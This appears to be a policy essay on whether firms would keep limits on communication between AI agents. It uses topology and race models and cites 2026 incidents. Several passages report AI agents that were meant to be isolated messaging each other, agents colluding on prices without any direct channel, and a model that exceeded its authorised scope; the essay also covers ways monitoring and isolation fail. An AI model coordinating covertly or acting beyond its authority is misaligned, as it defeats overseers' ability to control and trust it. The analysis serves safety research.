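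Ideas can spread faster still by passing through other agents. Suppose an idea starts with one agent, and every agent that reads it includes it in its next message. If k of the eight agents have the idea, an agent that doesn't have it will read it in the next exchange with probability

1 − (7 − k)(6 − k) / 42.

At the start, k is 1 and the probability is 2/7, so the idea reaches two more agents on average in the first exchange. By the third exchange it has reached nearly everyone.

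The table compares this with a ring and with two fixed groups of four. The members of each group all read each other, and a single two-way link joins the groups. The figures are the average number of other agents the idea has reached.

| | Ring | Random peers | Two groups, link open | Two groups, link blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| After 1 exchange | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
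| After 2 exchanges | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| After 3 exchanges | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| After 4 exchanges | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The two-group arrangement is denser than the ring or the random peers, but it is the only one here in which closing one link confines an idea to half the agents. A density cap of 0.3 would forbid it but allow random peers, where closing any single link would not stop an idea from spreading.

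Stopping at round three allows only two exchanges. The idea then reaches 5.2 of the other seven agents on average, and all seven in about 28 per cent of debates. Early stopping therefore saves tokens and offers a little protection, but it protects only if agents forget everything between questions, because otherwise the idea keeps spreading in the next debate.

Programs that draw a new graph for each task raise the same problem over a longer period. Each graph may be sparse, but an agent that keeps its memory between tasks could eventually communicate with most of the others. A limit meant to keep agents apart has to cover every link they have had since their memory was last erased.

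### Fixed groups joined by reviewed links

In the two-group arrangement, a person, an ordinary program or another model can review messages on the link between the groups and decide which may cross. Tomašev and colleagues propose slow, monitored gateways between agents with different functions, which work in much the same way. The reviewer has to read only two messages in each exchange, one in each direction, whereas eight agents with random peers would produce eight.

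GoAgent is the closest of these systems to this design, since it joins tightly linked teams by a few selected links. Its high scores suggest that dividing agents into teams need not lower accuracy on short questions. Shore and colleagues' experiment with people also offers some support, because participants in tight clusters with few links between them earned more than those in a ring. But GoAgent chooses new teams for each question, and nobody reviewed the messages between groups in either case. The results therefore don't measure the delay from review, the resources the reviewer would use or the harm from blocking useful messages.

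If a review takes as long as one exchange, the longest route in the eight-agent example grows from three exchanges to four. The reviewer's mistakes could matter more than this delay. If it wrongly blocks 5 per cent of useful messages and a task needs ten messages to get through, all ten will do so only about 60 per cent of the time, unless agents can find out that the reviewer has blocked a message and rephrase it.

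The amount of material that groups have to exchange probably matters most. Two groups in a debate could exchange a sentence or two about their current answers. Groups that each hold different information could keep messages short by asking for what they need before anyone sends it, and a program like Consilience could decide when to ask. But two groups writing parts of the same software may need to exchange whole files, and reviewing those carefully could take as long as the work itself.

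A developer can keep that traffic low by grouping agents that share a lot of material. In the coding example, this would put the web reader and the coder in the same group, so their messages would no longer go through the reviewer, even though those messages most need checking.

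## Would firms keep communication limits under competitive pressure?

A safety rule might forbid a useful link, such as one from an agent that reads web pages to an agent that runs code. The firm running the agents would then have good reason to restore it. Whether the firm follows the rule depends on how valuable the link is, how much an accident would harm the firm, and what its competitors do.

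### A break-even model

If sparse communication improves results or saves money overall, firms will use it without a rule requiring it, as many already do. But these firms are only pruning messages they don't need, which is weak evidence of what they would do if limiting communication made results worse or lost them money.

Now suppose that a firm earns 100 a year and that a communication limit costs it 3, in lost sales and extra work. Without the limit, the firm has a 4 per cent chance each year of an incident that costs it 200. With the limit, the chance is 2 per cent. In general, a firm that cares only about money keeps a limit if

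C < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where C is the yearly cost of the limit, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an incident without and with it, and L is what an incident costs the firm. Here the limit saves 0.02 × 200 = 4 a year on average, so the firm keeps it.

Suppose the limit costs the firm 15 a year, and an incident would do 2,000 of harm in total, 200 of it to the firm. If the limit prevents 40 of harm a year on average, only 4 of that would have fallen on the firm. The firm therefore drops the limit, even though the total harm it prevents is greater than its cost.

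| Yearly cost of the limit | Net gain to the firm | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (a saving) | 6 | 42 |
| 3 | 1 | 37 |
| 15 | −11 | 25 |
| 50 | −46 | −10 |

(The last column treats the firm's whole cost as a loss to everyone. If part of it is sales that go to a competitor, the true loss is smaller.)

So a limit that costs between 4 and 40 is worth having, but the firm has no selfish reason to keep it. The width of that range depends on the gap between the firm's losses and everyone's losses. Better network design can lower C, the cost of the limit, but it can't close that gap.

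These numbers are invented, and the real probabilities are unknown. That makes the limit harder to justify, because a firm can see lost sales in its accounts but can only guess how many incidents it has avoided.

The guess may also overstate the limit's benefit. If agents can get round the limit and it cuts the chance of an incident only from 4 to 3.5 per cent, it saves the firm 1 a year, and the firm drops it even if it costs only 3. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI exchanged messages with one another. Both OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an outside investigation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), report this. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar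 incidents as agents become more capable.

Agents may be able to coordinate without messages. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents played a pricing game in which each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny, because they could all read a public board of listings. Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices independently, and limiting communication does little about dangers that arise from this similarity. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name.

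### What would change the numbers?

Cheaper tokens make sparse communication less attractive. Suppose a firm spends 10 of its 100 in revenue on tokens. Sparse links save 40 per cent of that, or 4, but the answers are worse and the firm loses 6 in sales. The net cost is 2, but the firm also saves 4 through fewer incidents, so it keeps the limit. If token prices then fall by 90 per cent, the links save only 0.4. The net cost rises to 5.6, more than the 4 saved on incidents, so the firm drops the limit even though the loss in quality is the same. Savings like AgentPrune's therefore support a limit only while tokens are a large expense. Tokens may remain a large expense even at lower prices, because firms may respond by running bigger groups of agents for longer.

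If more capable agents make better use of messages, a limit on communication would reduce their performance more. Anthropic tested this by asking agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In one arrangement, each agent searched its own part of the code alone. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents with a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

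Communication's apparent advantage is large partly because about half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had instructions to look. Within those directories, the two groups found about the same number of flaws per token. The experiment also compares full communication with none, so it can't show what a group with sparse communication would have found. Still, the agents with a forum built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this kind of coordination "will dominate over uncoordinated brute-force search".

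Anthropic ran a test similar to HiddenBench, in which the shared facts point to the wrong option, and its results show a change between generations of models more clearly. Groups of four Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts scored close to 100. Without any messages, nearly all of these groups would presumably have chosen wrongly. Removing communication would therefore reduce the accuracy of the Mythos 5 groups far more than that of the others, which is what we would expect if the tax on distributed information rises with ability.

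Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often made conflicting changes, and the groups abandoned much of the work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. The games were all bad, so collaboration had not yet produced anything a customer would pay for. But the same communication limit might reduce a firm's results very little with Opus 4.8 and much more with a model that collaborates well.

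Customers who want reliable systems could push firms toward less communication or more. They may prefer fewer links if errors spread through messages, but they would want more communication if their systems failed because agents couldn't coordinate. Anthropic saw such a failure when its agents had to share a job queue and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the queue with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic suggests a central forum, where agents could agree on rules, as a possible remedy.

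Firms also care how quickly they can find out what went wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, examined 851 records of agents at work and found that different topologies tend to fail differently. For example, chains lost information, while the central agent in a star tended to check results badly. They then asked a cheap model to diagnose the faults and scored it from 0 to 1, with missed faults and false alarms both lowering the score. It scored 0.173 from the records alone and 0.350 when it was also given the topology and its usual faults. A more expensive model scored 0.372 from the records alone. For 1,000 runs on one fixed topology, the cheap model with the added information would cost about 6 per cent as much as the expensive one.

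This gives a firm a selfish reason to keep its topology fixed and write it down, which is part of what a communication limit requires. It is a weaker reason to keep the topology sparse, since a fixed group in which every agent reads the same messages would benefit too. The cheap model also still gets many diagnoses wrong, with a score of 0.350.

Liability would raise L, the firm's own loss from an incident. The firm would keep a limit that costs 15 only if an incident would cost it at least 15 / 0.02 = 750, or 37.5 per cent of the total harm. A firm that earns 100 a year may not have 750 to lose, and bankruptcy caps what it can pay. It is also unclear how much of the harm courts would assign to a developer. After the July incident, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the affected company, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,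 companies say*, The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability and disclosure.

### When competitors drop the limit

How much a communication limit costs a firm depends partly on whether its competitors have one too. Suppose a limit costs a firm 15, with 13 from customers who leave for a faster competitor and 2 from extra work, and saves it 4 through fewer incidents. If every competitor adopts the same limit, those customers have no reason to leave, so the cost falls to 2. Each firm is then better off by 2 than if no firm had a limit. But the first firm to drop its limit could win customers from all the others.

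*To regulate or not* (2019) models this kind of race. Developers must complete a certain number of steps to reach a decisive lead in some field. Following safety procedures takes extra resources and slows a developer down. A developer that ignores the procedures risks a disaster that would harm only itself.

In a simplified version with two firms, the answer depends heavily on what the winner gets. The market is worth 100, the limit costs a firm 3, and a firm without the limit has a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out its share. If both firms make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one drops the limit, it could either win the whole market or gain only a slight lead, taking 52 to its competitor's 48.

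| Firm's choice | Winner takes all, competitor keeps limit | Winner takes all, competitor drops it | Shared market, competitor keeps limit | Shared market, competitor drops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 47 | −3 | 47 | 45 |
| Drop the limit | 80 | 40 | 41.6 | 40 |

(Expected income of the firm making the choice.)

If the winner takes everything, each firm does better by dropping the limit whatever the other does, so both end up with 40 when they could have had 47. Being a day late is as bad as being a year late, so even a very small capability tax could be enough to make firms drop the limit. In the shared market, each firm does better by keeping the limit, whatever the other does.

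Most current products that use groups of agents look more like the shared market, since a coding assistant that solves 2 per cent fewer tasks loses only some of its customers. The winner-takes-all version fits better if firms use the agents to build the next generation of AI and a small lead in that work grows into a large one. Firms might then keep communication limits in their products but drop them in their own research, where agents with an unwanted aim are probably most dangerous.

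The model is too optimistic because it assumes that a disaster harms only the careless firm. If outsiders bear most of the harm, as in the break-even example, that firm has more reason to drop the limit.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the claim that racing is each side's best choice regardless of what the other does. They argue that people overestimate the rewards of winning and underestimate the risks, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. In the winner-takes-all example, a firm that drops the limit can expect 80 if its competitor keeps the limit, but only 40 if the competitor drops it too, which is less than the 47 it had. If the competitor follows with probability q, dropping the limit yields 40q + 80(1 − q) on average, which is below 47 only when q is above 0.825. Their argument about overestimated rewards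 may be stronger here, since smaller rewards for winning would make the example more like the shared market.

Customers and competitors can measure a product's speed and accuracy, so they may notice the capability tax. They can't easily see the communication limit, which is a setting in a program on the firm's own computers. A firm that secretly drops its limit gets the benefit without provoking competitors to respond, and a firm that can't check on its competitors may assume they have dropped theirs.

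Knowing more about competitors does not always help, though. In the best-known model of such races, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risk. It would therefore help most if firms could verify each other's communication limits without learning exactly how far ahead or behind they were.

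*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support for this worry about falling behind. In the experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money immediately, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain who chose unsafe development. People's own early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. The participants weren't running companies with boards, lawyers and safety staff, but the result suggests that a firm might keep a limit while it leads and abandon it when it starts to lose.

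### What did firms do in 2026?

The clearest evidence against lasting limits is that Anthropic withdrew a safety pledge. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, reports that the leading developers' early safety policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in such cases. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race models predict this behaviour, and it occurred at a company that had made safety central to its public identity.

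Yet developers stopped work several times later that year. OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release after the July incident and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It says the work on safeguards came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic had dropped its pledge, but it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

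These decisions show that firms will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety while competitors keep working, but they are weak evidence about a permanent limit on communication because a pause is temporary. Suppose that after an alarming event, a firm puts the chance of another incident in the next few weeks at 10 per cent. If an incident would cost it 200, a pause that removes the danger saves 20 on average, so the firm will accept a single loss of 15. It would refuse a limit that costs 15 a year and saves 4 a year.

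Permanent limits are also harder to sustain than pauses because memories of incidents fade. A firm decides on a pause just after something has gone wrong, when the danger seems greatest, but it has to keep reconsidering a permanent limit, often after years without an incident. If it comes to believe that the limit only cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the limit will seem to save little. The limit may be the reason those years were quiet, but the firm can't easily tell.

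Shelving a model is slightly better evidence than pausing, because the firm gives up a finished product. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and could apply what it had learned to a later model. A model that exceeds its authority may also be hard to sell, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to be cautious.

The controls that OpenAI kept after its first pause are a better comparison with a communication limit. They include stricter isolation of risky workloads and automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* calls the resulting slower training cycles a "hidden operational tax". OpenAI has chosen to accept this slowdown continuously, but had done so for only weeks when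 it described the new system. Whether it keeps the controls through a year in which a competitor is ahead will be more informative.

### What developers now say about messages between agents

OpenAI has not responded by reducing communication within its approved groups of agents. Its account states that agent communication "is not problematic behavior on its own". Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company trains its most advanced models to communicate through an official tool so they can work quickly and divide up tasks. An agent can start a few others, delegate work to them and exchange information with them.

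The new restrictions apply to communication outside that tool. OpenAI is isolating agents more strictly and training them to distrust instructions from unverified channels. It also plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs.

This is a partial limit on communication, since agents working on the same task may exchange messages but agents on different tasks may not. It should impose almost no capability tax, because agents on unrelated tasks have little legitimate need to communicate. OpenAI also benefits from enforcing it in tests, since a test of one agent is worthless if others supply the answers. This limit is therefore probably the most likely to last, but it does not address groups of agents that develop an unwanted aim while working on the same task.

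Training agents to collaborate may also make the limit harder to enforce. OpenAI believes that agents trained with the official tool learned a general habit of collaborating, which in rare cases they carried over to settings where the tool was off. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist argues that the incentives to expand this kind of training "are strong", and expects the training to become more complex as developers prepare agents for larger tasks. He adds that training under a tight token budget could push agents towards terse messages that people find harder to interpret. A firm that saves money by shortening messages could make its communication limit harder to monitor.

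Anthropic treats coordination as a skill that agents still need to learn. It compares them with people who have no courts, reputations or colleagues with long memories to help them decide whom to trust. It proposes building such institutions for agents, which would make their communication safer without reducing it. Neither company has publicly proposed a permanent cap on how many peers an agent may contact.

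### Does any law require a limit?

In September 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits the companies to four layers of oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the process. One aim is to keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.

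None of these layers restricts which agents may exchange messages. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Those meetings could produce a shared communication limit, which would remove the fear of losing customers to a competitor without one. Auditors will assess whether each company's controls work as intended, so they could check a communication limit if a company listed it as a control. But a company can avoid that check by not listing the limit.

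The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it sets standards for human oversight and robustness in high-risk uses. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concentrate on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. None of the three laws prescribes which agents in a group may communicate with each other. A developer could limit communication as one way to meet its duties under these laws, and if it wrote the limit into a published plan, outsiders would be more likely to notice if it later dropped the limit.

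Any future rule would also have to deal with agents that belong to different firms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Australian government commissioned, distinguishes three settings. A single organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The framework makes no policy recommendations, but it helps show where a firm's own limit would stop working.

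A firm can set the communication topology only among agents it controls. If its customers and suppliers start doing business through agents, a limit on outside contacts will cost it sales, and it can't control whom those outside agents talk to. Two of its own agents that have no direct link might both deal with the same supplier's agent, which could pass information between them and make the firm's limits less protective.

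### Will the limits last?

The best case for optimism is that firms rarely have to choose between communication limits and competitiveness. In small debates, and on tasks that one agent can do alone, the tax is low enough that cheaper operation, simpler fault-finding and fear of another incident could outweigh it. Firms have also accepted much larger costs for short periods. If auditors start checking limits and the leading companies agree on common standards, each can keep its own limit without giving the others an advantage. On this view, the July incident led every developer to raise its estimates of both p₀ and L, so limits that had seemed not worth adopting now look worthwhile.

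The strongest reason to expect firms to drop the limits is that the few tasks with a high tax are the ones that matter most. These are large projects with scattered information, probably including research on AI itself, where a small lead may be very valuable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developing advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier, and that racing also encourages secrecy. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An agreement among six American companies doesn't bind other developers, and the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

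Even a firm that means to keep a limit may not notice when the limit fails. OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs before the July incident, according to the company's own account, reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Firms would also have to enforce the limit on agents trained to collaborate, while under pressure to release products.

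The optimistic case is more convincing for ordinary products, and the pessimistic case for the most capable systems that firms use internally. In both settings, firms can weaken a limit by granting exceptions without openly dropping it. Suppose a limit blocks ten links, and each blocked link lowers the yearly chance of an incident by 0.2 percentage points, which saves the firm 0.4 a year. The whole limit costs 3, but two of the links account for 1.2 each and the other eight for only 0.075 each.

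If the firm must keep or drop the whole limit, it will keep it, because 3 is less than 4. If it can make exceptions, it will reopen the two valuable links and gain 0.8 a year from each. With total harm of 2,000 per incident, each reopened link adds an average of 4 a year in expected harm, almost all of it to other people. The firm would still have eight of its ten restrictions and could truthfully report that it limits communication between its agents. If the two most useful links are also the most dangerous, as the link from the web reader to the coder may be, reopening them could remove most of the protection.
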